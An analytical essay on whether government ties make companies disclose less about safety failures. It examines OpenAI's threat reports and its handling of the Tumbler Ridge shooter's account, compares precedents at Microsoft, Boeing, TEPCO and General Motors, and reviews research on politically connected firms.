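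The subject of OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, makes its publication easier to justify. It covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian campaign about the war between the US and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under their names. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4, while few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. Some of the Russian claims spread so widely that officials in Latin America had to deny them.

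Publishing these cases told the public something new. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously attributed some of the activity to Russia. OpenAI was also careful about whom it blamed, and didn't name a government agency in either case. Similarly, in October 2025 it said it couldn't confirm that the Korean-speaking hackers were linked to North Korea, although their behaviour matched what security researchers associate with that country. A company that only wanted to please Washington would have had little reason to hold back, since few people there would have defended North Korea.

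### Innocent reasons for the pattern

Hostile states may dominate the reports simply because they misuse AI the most. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose documents pointed to an influence effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Few governments could run anything so large. But the estimate comes from the user's own status reports, and no comparable documents exist for other countries. An ally with a smaller or more careful programme might leave no such evidence.

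Hostile states are also easier to catch. OpenAI blocks access from China, Russia and North Korea, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anyone who connects from a blocked country is already breaking the company's rules, and usually has to hide their location to do it. An allied agency can buy an account openly. It may also have a contract, and the company's rules, which define misuse, could then permit uses that would count as abuse by a foreign police force.

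A company may publish more cases from some countries simply because it detects more of the misuse that comes from them. Suppose 100 campaigns from blocked countries and 100 from allied countries misuse a model, and the company catches 40 from blocked countries and 10 from allied ones. If it publishes every case it catches, 80 per cent of its reports will be about campaigns from blocked countries, even though those campaigns were only half the total and the company had no political motive in choosing what to publish.

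Legal risk also affects whom a company can name. An accused business or individual in a friendly country could sue for defamation, and a government customer could object that the company had broken confidentiality. A Chinese police department is unlikely to do either. Even naming a front organisation can start a dispute. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* connected Russian accounts to the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute responded with an angry statement disputing press coverage of the report. The statement carried no person's name and did not address UNICEF's denial that UNICEF was the institute's partner.

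These explanations could account for most of the pattern in the table. They explain less well why OpenAI devoted a whole report to the data-centre and tariff campaigns, which had almost no effect. To show political selection, a researcher would need the cases a company caught but decided not to publish. If those included well-documented operations by allied governments, with at least as much impact as the published ones, the innocent explanations would look weak.

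Outside groups sometimes expose domestic misuse without the companies' help. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a US site that used false bylines much as the Iranian operators did. The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, exposed the site. Nobody has established which model the site used, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI ignored misuse of its own product.

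### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's head of global policy to Canada's AI minister, gives the company's explanation of how it handled the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for telling the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral and decided against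 it. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the police about the first account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed this on 21 February, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The public had learned of the account the day before, when OpenAI confirmed the ban to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

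According to the British Columbia government, as reported by the Canadian radio site Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials on 11 February, the day after the shooting, and didn't mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

This is weak evidence of concealment, although it looks bad. OpenAI's representatives at the meeting may not have known that the attacker was a banned user, since the company needed a name before it could match the account. If they did know, they may have thought that the police should hear first, which would fit the request for an RCMP contact. An internal message showing that they knew about the account and decided to keep quiet to protect the meeting would be stronger evidence. Without one, the episode mainly shows that OpenAI's existing relationship with a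 government didn't lead it to tell officials there straight away.

Pressure from the federal government had a clearer effect. Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In it, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on the rules for referring users to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started revising its criteria with experts in mental health and law enforcement several months earlier, before the shooting became a scandal. Under the new rules, staff can refer a user who may be about to commit violence even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI didn't promise in the letter to check other old bans against the new rules, which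 might have been the quickest way to find similar cases.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in California, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Lawyers would probably advise any company to refuse such a request from a government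 preparing to sue it, so the refusal is weak evidence about the effect of government ties.

In February 2026, the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI published a threat report on seven operations it had disrupted. All seven were scams, foreign influence campaigns or attempts to approach people in the US under false pretences. None concerned a lone user who had alarmed OpenAI's reviewers by writing about violence. OpenAI could present itself as having stopped an attacker in the published cases, but before the shooting it had seen a warning and not shared it.

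There was also a good reason not to publicise the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. It belonged to a teenager who, as far as anyone knew, had not committed a crime. OpenAI has argued that reporting too many users can do harm, for example when police arrive unexpectedly at someone's home. A company with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who would never hurt anyone. The dispute was over whether to tell the police privately, and a public report would have been wrong in either case. OpenAI could have published the number of users it banned for violent content and the number it referred to the police without exposing anyone.

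### Cases without totals

Threat reports are good proof that a kind of misuse exists, and they can also help other investigators. In October 2025, OpenAI said an Anthropic report had helped it link an influence operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. The FBI has issued public warnings about one of the scams in OpenAI's February 2026 report. For these uses, a company's reasons for publishing a case matter little if the facts are right.

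The reports are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is or who is responsible for it. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a larger communications budget. Companies also learn much of what they know from the offenders. OpenAI's main evidence of the damage was the sums that scammers boasted of in their own messages, which it warned it couldn't verify.

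Each developer can also see only how its own service is used. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, although it thought other advanced models probably showed the same patterns. Nobody has a similar view of models that people download and run on their own machines. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the Chinese influence effort used such models, especially Chinese ones. Misuse may appear concentrated in ChatGPT and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic monitor them.

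When companies give overall figures, they tend to give flattering ones. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. It did not publish the two numbers behind the ratio. Three million checks and one million scams would give the same ratio as three thousand checks and one thousand scams, but a million scams would be a far more serious problem.

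A yearly table of banned accounts would help more than another case study. It could list bans by type of misuse and region, the number the company reported to the police, and the share it described in public. An outside auditor could check a sample of the unpublished cases for operations by allied governments. If OpenAI had published, for example, that it banned 1,000 accounts for violent content in 2025 and referred two to the police, Canadian officials could have asked about its threshold for referrals before the shooting.

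## What did other industries do after safety failures?

Outsiders rarely see the internal messages that would show why an AI company kept quiet. They know more about some older industries, where former employees have talked and legislatures and prosecutors have demanded documents. Microsoft, Boeing, the Japanese electricity company TEPCO and the carmaker General Motors all had close ties to a government, and all were slow to disclose a danger. The evidence that the tie caused the delay is strong in some cases and almost absent in others.

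### Microsoft's unrepaired flaw

Microsoft is the closest precedent. It sells software to many of the agencies that now buy AI, and it holds many of the records that show whether its products have failed. In June 2024 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. Harris had found a flaw in a Microsoft program that millions of people used to log on at work. An intruder could use the flaw to pose as a legitimate employee and read sensitive files without setting off alarms.

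Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to switch off a feature, which let them reach all their programs with a single logon, until the company had a permanent fix. He told ProPublica that a product manager refused, calling it "a business decision, not a technical one." According to Harris, the manager said that announcing the flaw would alert hackers, and that switching off the feature would disrupt federal employees, who had to log on with smart cards, and might alienate the government, one of Microsoft's largest customers. The manager also said it could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract for cloud computing and would give up an advantage over Okta, a rival seller of logon software.

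In late 2017, the security company CyberArk published a description of the same flaw, which removed most of the reason to worry about alerting hackers. Microsoft made no public comment and kept to its decision. Harris warned some customers himself, including the New York Police Department, and left the company in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian state hackers had used the flaw to take data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

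Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Most of the outside researchers CyberArk consulted before publishing saw little to worry about, which gives Microsoft's reply some support. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said the hackers had used the technique in only 15 per cent, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then.

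Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time that Microsoft wouldn't act, which is good evidence that it refused. Other former employees confirmed that its chief executive badly wanted the Pentagon contract. But the claim that the contract influenced the refusal rests on Harris's memory of what the manager told him. The manager did not return ProPublica's calls, and Harris now works for a competitor.

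Microsoft also faced pressures unrelated to government. Its security response centre was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and employees in the cloud division were promoted for releasing new features rather than fixing old ones. The federal business probably contributed to the refusal, but Microsoft might have refused without it. An email in which the product team weighed the repair against the contract would be much stronger evidence that the contract mattered.

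The government kept buying from Microsoft, which later won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Google and Oracle. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet about a flaw would not lose them a large contract, even when the government was among the victims.

### A correction that took six months

In a separate breach in May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board, which the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents, drew its members from government and industry. It could not fine Microsoft or force it to give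 evidence.

The State Department discovered the breach and told Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft told the Commerce Department, another victim, a week later, and told the public on 11 July. The FBI said that Microsoft's help had been critically important, but the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to approach the company because Microsoft was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause.

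On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation, including a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained a key to its systems. It soon realised it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation. In November it admitted to the Board that the statement was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft knew the cause could not judge how much risk remained.

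The Board did not attribute the delay to Microsoft's federal business, and the government's role in this case favoured openness. Microsoft cooperated fully with the inquiry, but it published the correction only after the Board pressed it with repeated questions and the threat of embarrassment. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Smith, in testimony prepared for Congress that June, accepted responsibility for every issue the inquiry raised.

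The State Department noticed the breach partly because it paid for a premium service that recorded who had opened its email. Microsoft had never collected this data for customers without the service, so it could not supply it to them afterwards. A company that controls its customers' records can therefore affect whether they discover its failures. The Board told cloud companies to stop charging extra for basic security records.

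### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing depended on the US government as a customer, a promoter and a regulator. GBH's *Airplane Grounding Tests Boeing's Influence in Washington* (2019) describes the company as the country's largest exporter and second-largest defence contractor, and reports that it spent $15 million on lobbying in 2018. A former Boeing executive was acting defence secretary. The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner, had worked for Boeing's trade association.

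The FAA had also delegated part of the approval work to Boeing. Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked the company's designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, followed an 18-month investigation in which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records.

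These records show Boeing had an early warning. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents recording the result. The committee accepted that the law did not require disclosure, but argued that it should be changed to do so.

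Boeing also played down the software itself. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful, and within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

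Boeing wanted to avoid extra training for financial reasons. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The discount would have gone to a private customer, but it depended on a government decision, and the FAA was more likely to require simulator training the more it learned about MCAS.

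Boeing's handling of a faulty cockpit alert is a simpler example of concealment. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing learned that it did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash.

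After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing used its access to the president. *Boeing CEO Said to Assure Trump of 737 Safety in Call* (Sink and Johnsson, 2019) reports that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called Donald Trump on 12 March and expressed confidence in the aircraft. That evening the FAA said it had no basis to ground the fleet, although China, the European Union and many other authorities had already done so.

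The FAA had declared Boeing's best-selling aircraft airworthy on 11 March, the day before the call in which Boeing reassured the president. The call therefore cannot explain the agency's original position, though it might have helped to prolong it. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing asked for an urgent meeting with the FAA and presented data showing that the two flights had behaved alike, along with physical evidence from the crash site. This evidence led the FAA's head of safety to recommend grounding the fleet, and the agency did so that afternoon.

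The FAA's conduct supports a charge of regulatory capture, a term the committee used. FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. In February 2019, after the first crash, an FAA office drafted a review that found no rule violations in Boeing's work on MCAS.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". But the main finding about concealment does not depend on the committee, because Boeing admitted in January 2021 to a conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million penalty, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve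 conspiracy fraud charge*.

Boeing is therefore much better evidence than Microsoft that a government tie can make a company say less, because Boeing's own documents explain its silence in terms of FAA approval and the cost of training. They don't show that its defence contracts influenced what its engineers told the FAA.

Boeing soon asked the government for another favour. After the crashes, Congress required by law that new aircraft approved after 27 December 2022 have modern cockpit alerts. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Boeing said it might cancel both unless Congress waived the rule, according to Fox Business' *Boeing dealt setback on New 737 Max models*. *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that the company lobbied heavily for months and won the support of congressional leaders that December.

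Senator Maria Cantwell added a condition to Boeing's waiver requiring new safety equipment on existing MAX aircraft, and a Boeing executive supported her proposal, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022). Passengers on those aircraft may have benefited. Still, Congress relaxed a rule it had written two years earlier in response to 346 deaths, and it did so for the company responsible, which could threaten to cancel aircraft that airlines had ordered.

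The FAA also kept delegating work to Boeing. In May 2022 it renewed the company's authority for three years instead of the usual five, to ensure Boeing carried out improvements, according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*.

### TEPCO and its regulator

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a regional monopoly, charged government-approved prices and ran nuclear plants that were central to national energy policy. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

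In August 2002, Japan's nuclear safety agency said it suspected TEPCO of falsifying inspection records in 29 cases, going back to the 1980s. Many of the cases involved cracks in reactor parts. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

The government had known about some of this since 2000, when an inspector who had worked for General Electric at one of the plants wrote to the ministry. The New York Times reported in 2011 that officials asked TEPCO to investigate itself and gave the company the inspector's name. Future informants could conclude that the regulator might expose them too.

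The rules gave TEPCO's staff a reason to hide even harmless cracks. Japan had no standard for how much wear a working reactor could safely have, so reporting a small crack could mean a long and expensive shutdown. In 2003 Japan began to let operators run reactors with cracks that an engineering assessment had found safe. This gave staff less reason to hide minor cracks, because they could now report them without stopping the plant. The change can also look like a reward for misconduct, because the industry had wanted it.

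On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission with legal powers to investigate, and the commission interviewed more than 1,100 people. In 2012 it concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that a safety body had told the operators they need not plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. The electricity companies' association had lobbied against stricter rules, partly because it feared new requirements would help people suing to close plants. TEPCO's own engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach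 15.7 metres at Fukushima, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. The company gave the regulator this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

TEPCO is the clearest of the four cases, because an inquiry with legal powers examined the company's relationship with its regulator and blamed that relationship. The regulator had approved the plants and promoted the industry, so any failure would embarrass it too, and it helped TEPCO avoid questions. Fear of losing a government customer played little part.

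### General Motors and a suspicious date

In 2009 the US Treasury rescued General Motors (GM) and became its majority owner. The Treasury sold its last GM shares on 9 December 2013. Two months later, on 7 February 2014, GM told the road safety regulator that it would recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths.

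GM announced the recall only after the government had sold its shares in the company, so government ownership may appear to have kept GM quiet. The government did have a motive to delay a recall. It had put about $49.5 billion into GM and recovered about $39 billion, and a recall before the sale might have lowered the share price and increased the loss.

The longer history doesn't fit this story. GM approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet the company's own specification. By 2005, its engineers had received reports of engines cutting out, and managers had rejected repairs as too slow or too expensive. In 2006, an engineer approved a better switch without changing the part number, which misled GM's investigators for years. The road safety regulator considered opening an investigation in 2007 but decided against it. GM and the regulator made all these decisions before the government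 owned any shares in the company.

GM started looking before the Treasury sold its shares, so the sale did not prompt the search. In April 2013, while the Treasury was still a shareholder, a lawyer for a dead driver's family revealed in a lawsuit that the part had changed. GM then hired an outside expert, who confirmed the finding that autumn. GM's recall committee discussed the matter on 17 December, eight days after the sale, and postponed a decision until the end of January.

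Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that staff had failed to understand how the airbags worked, passed the problem from committee to committee and avoided responsibility. GM was paying him, and his law firm had advised the company before, so his report needs support from other sources. Prosecutors provided some in 2015, when GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. Neither Valukas nor the prosecutors blamed GM's failures on the Treasury's ownership of shares in the company.

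A message in which managers discussed delaying the recall until after the share sale would change this judgement. Without one, the date is a coincidence that fits a plausible motive. The same caution applies when an AI company discloses an incident just after winning a contract or a favourable law. Anyone who suspects a connection should first check how the company behaved before the tie existed.

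### How far the comparison goes

In all four companies, someone outside had to act, or people had to come to harm, before the company acknowledged the danger.

| Danger | Company knew by | Company acknowledged it | What happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's logon flaw | 2017 | December 2020 | Hackers used it |
| Microsoft's mistaken explanation | November 2023 | March 2024 | An official inquiry kept asking |
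| Boeing's broken alert | August 2017 | After October 2018 | An airliner crashed |
| TEPCO's cracked reactor parts | Late 1980s | August 2002 | An inspector wrote to the ministry |
| GM's ignition switch | Spring 2012 | February 2014 | A family sued |

AI developers may face less pressure of this kind. An airliner crash is public within hours, and investigators can recover the flight recorder. Many AI incidents happen inside private tests and leave traces only in the developer's logs. An outside victim may notice something wrong, as the State Department did in 2023, but only if it keeps its own good records.

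American AI developers also have no equivalent of the FAA. They don't need a federal license to sell a model, and the review system that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. With no approval to lose, they lack Boeing's main reason for hiding information. But investigators would also have much less evidence. Certification required Boeing to submit documents at each stage, so investigators could compare what it had told the FAA with what it knew. Most AI models have no such official record to compare with the developer's own documents.

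The number of suppliers matters too. Few companies can build large airliners or run cloud services for the Pentagon, and both Boeing and Microsoft kept their government business after serious failures. Few companies can build the most capable AI models either, but that doesn't guarantee an AI developer similar leniency, since the Defense Department excluded Anthropic. A government can punish one AI developer while several others offer comparable models. If agencies came to depend on one developer's tools, the threat of exclusion would be much weaker.

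Famous scandals can also mislead, because companies with government ties may be more likely to be investigated. Suppose 1,000 companies each hide a danger, half of them have close ties to a government, and those ties have no effect on secrecy. Legislatures might still investigate 20 of the companies with ties, because officials had approved the product or were among the victims, and only two of the others. The official reports would describe ten companies with ties for every one without, even though both groups had behaved alike. Official inquiries are the best evidence about any single case, but relying on them makes this bias worse.

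Companies that disclosed a problem early are also missing from these four scandals. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes collect many reports of near misses, but an airline that reports one and fixes the cause seldom faces a parliamentary inquiry. Concealment that nobody discovered is missing too, because it never became public. Boeing and TEPCO show that a government tie can make a company hide a danger, but four scandals can't show how often that happens. To measure that, researchers have to count all the firms in an industry, including those that never had a scandal, as some studies of nuclear inspections have done.

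## Do politically connected firms report less?

Economists have compared thousands of firms with and without government ties, most of which never had a scandal. Firms with close links to politicians tend to publish less reliable accounts and receive lighter punishment, but firms that win government contracts tend to tell investors more. Most of this research concerns financial reporting, because listed companies publish accounts in a standard form every year and no comparable record exists for safety incidents.

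### The accounts of connected firms

*The quality of accounting information in politically connected firms* (Chaney, Faccio and Parsley, 2010) covers 4,954 companies in 19 countries, including 209 with political connections. A company counted as connected if one of its top officers, or a shareholder with at least 10 per cent of the votes, was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was close to a politician or party. The Italian publisher Arnoldo Mondadori Editore counted as connected because Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister, controlled it. Neither selling to a government nor being owned by one was enough to make a company connected.

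The study judged the quality of accounts by their accruals, the entries that separate a company's reported earnings from the cash it takes in. A company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in March usually counts the income in December. Some of these entries depend on managers' judgement, which managers can abuse. Chaney and colleagues predicted each company's accruals from its sales growth, its profitability and the state of the economy, and then measured how much the unexplained part varied between 2001 and 2005. Large, unpredictable swings make it harder for investors to tell how a company is doing.

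The swings were about 12 per cent larger at connected companies, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as size, debt, volatile sales and corruption in the home country. The effect is modest and lost statistical significance when they left out either Japan or the United Kingdom. Only 13 of the connected companies were American. Large swings also don't prove that anyone hid anything, since bad estimates by managers produce them too.

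Chaney and colleagues found that poor-quality accounts did not make a company more likely to gain a political connection later. They tested this to see whether companies with poor accounts seek out politicians, rather than becoming careless once connected. The test covered 74 companies whose connections they could date, and they warned that this group was small.

They also found that poor accounts were associated with higher borrowing costs only at unconnected companies, perhaps because politicians press banks to lend to connected ones. Connected companies may therefore take less care with their accounts, because poor accounts do less to raise their borrowing costs. In the disclosure decision described earlier, this would reduce the penalty for hiding information, and it would not require anyone to intend to deceive.

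### Contractors that tell investors more

The main evidence against the idea that government ties make companies report less comes from government purchasing. Samuels (2018), in *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, matched more than $7 trillion of US government contracts, awarded between 2000 and 2016, with the records of listed companies. The sample has 79,383 yearly observations, 23,182 of them for companies with contracts.

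Before awarding a contract, US officials check a supplier's finances, accounting system and internal controls. Under some contracts, they later audit its costs in detail. Samuels argued that companies improve their internal records to pass these checks, and that managers who know more about their own business can tell investors more.

Companies in the top tenth by contract size relative to sales were about 11 per cent more likely than companies with no contracts to publish a forecast of their results. They also issued about two more forecasts a year (the average for all companies was 4.8) and announced their earnings about two and a half days sooner.

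These companies may have been more open before they won contracts, so Samuels also followed companies that had just started selling to the government and compared them with similar companies that had not. The new contractors published more forecasts, on more subjects, than the comparison group. But they were no more likely than before to publish a forecast at all, and their gain in speed disappeared when Samuels compared each company only with its own past.

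Two further tests make it less likely that the link between large contracts and openness arises because companies like to publish good news, such as a contract award. First, the link was stronger where the government checked more closely, for instance where it reimbursed a supplier's costs instead of paying a fixed price. Second, Samuels looked at what happened after Congress created a board in 1970, over the industry's objections, to write cost accounting standards for defence contractors. The share of trading days on which a contractor's share price did not move fell by about 2 percentage points, or five days a year, relative to other companies in the same industries. Investors trade less when they know less, so days without movement are a rough sign of poor information. The 72 contractors in this test already had large military contracts, so the news of winning one can't explain the change.

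In the version accepted by the *Accounting Review*, Samuels (2020) attributes the improvement to the record-keeping that contracts require. This implies that a contract makes a company more open if the contract requires good records.

But these records are financial, and none of Samuels's measures shows whether a contractor told anyone about a dangerous product. Boeing told investors in its 2014 annual report, which Samuels quotes, that government agencies routinely audited its contract performance, costs and internal controls. Boeing was playing down MCAS to the aviation regulator in those years, but auditors checking the cost of military contracts had no reason to examine the flight controls of a civilian airliner.

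*Government as Ally (2025)*, a study of listed Chinese companies, is consistent with Samuels. Companies that won government contracts exaggerated their earnings less than comparable companies, including those that had bid and lost. The comparison with losing bidders is useful because both groups wanted government business. The study attributes this result partly to stronger internal controls and partly to the winners having less need to impress the public.

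*Insider Trading Reforms and Corporate Transparency* (2025) reports that companies with large government contracts issued fewer and vaguer forecasts than other companies after the STOCK Act, a 2012 US law, restricted share trading by government officials. One possible reason is that contractors had less contact with officials and so learned less about contract renewals and coming policy changes. If so, some of the forecasts that make contractors look transparent depended on private access to officials.

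Contractors also care about who sees the information they give the government. Federal rules can require a bidder to hand over confidential business information, which outsiders may then request under the Freedom of Information Act. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became more willing to bid after a Supreme Court ruling better protected this information. A company may therefore disclose a great deal to its government customer on the understanding that none of it will become public.

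### Slower detection and lighter punishment

Research on lobbying and donations is less encouraging, but much of it measures what regulators do rather than what companies disclose. In *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, Yu and Yu (2008) examined 205 large corporate frauds that came to light in the United States between 1998 and 2004. They used public lobbying records to identify which companies lobbied the federal government.

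Frauds went undetected for an average of 711 days at companies that lobbied and 594 days at those that did not. If lobbying made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the raw comparison is not very strong evidence. The gap grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size and market valuation in the same industry. The published version, Yu and Yu (2011), reports the same raw gap of 117 days.

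Yu and Yu also recorded who exposed each fraud first. Regulators did so in 12 per cent of cases at companies that lobbied and 19 per cent at those that didn't, though these percentages rest on few cases because regulators exposed only 34 of the 205 frauds. Lobbying had no significant relationship with how often the company itself was first to reveal the fraud, which is the closest thing in this research to self-reporting. The study is therefore stronger evidence that regulators overlook fraud at companies that lobby than that these companies report less.

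It is also unclear whether the lobbying or the fraud came first. Companies in the sample that lobbied spent an average of $2.08 million a year on it during their frauds and $1.61 million at other times. Some may have spent more on lobbying because they had a fraud to hide, and those companies would have been secretive with or without a government tie.

Political connections seem to help companies accused of breaking the rules. In *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, Correia (2014) examined cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Companies with long-standing connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement, and received lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC had a larger effect.

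Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC examined politically connected companies more closely. SEC staff review companies' financial reports and send comment letters that question them. Connected companies were more likely to get these reviews, which also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese and colleagues concluded that this pattern is inconsistent with regulatory capture, which could otherwise explain Correia's finding. Both findings can hold if the SEC questions connected companies more and punishes them less, since a company can answer a letter and correct its accounts without paying a fine.

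Researchers still know little about how often companies spend money in politics specifically to avoid enforcement, as the legal scholar Reilly Steel notes in *Lobbying Against Enforcement*. Companies usually have several reasons to lobby, and the disclosure rules that Yu and Yu relied on require them to report only their total lobbying spending, not how much they spent on each subject.

### A test that uses close elections

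Companies choose which politicians to support, so those with political connections may differ from others in ways that researchers can't see. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, avoided much of this problem by studying congressional elections won by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so if two companies donate to candidates in them, one may gain an ally in Congress and the other may not, largely by chance.

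The study linked donations by companies' political committees between 1980 and 2010 to enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It covered 4,805 yearly observations of companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated companies just as often whether their candidates had won or lost, but those whose candidates had won received fewer and smaller penalties.

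The effect was modest. Heitz and colleagues measured the share of a company's close-race candidates who won. When that share was about 32 percentage points higher, a typical difference between companies, total penalties were roughly 4.4 per cent lower. The reduction was larger when the politician had more influence over the agency, for example through a seat on a relevant committee, and when the company mattered more to the politician.

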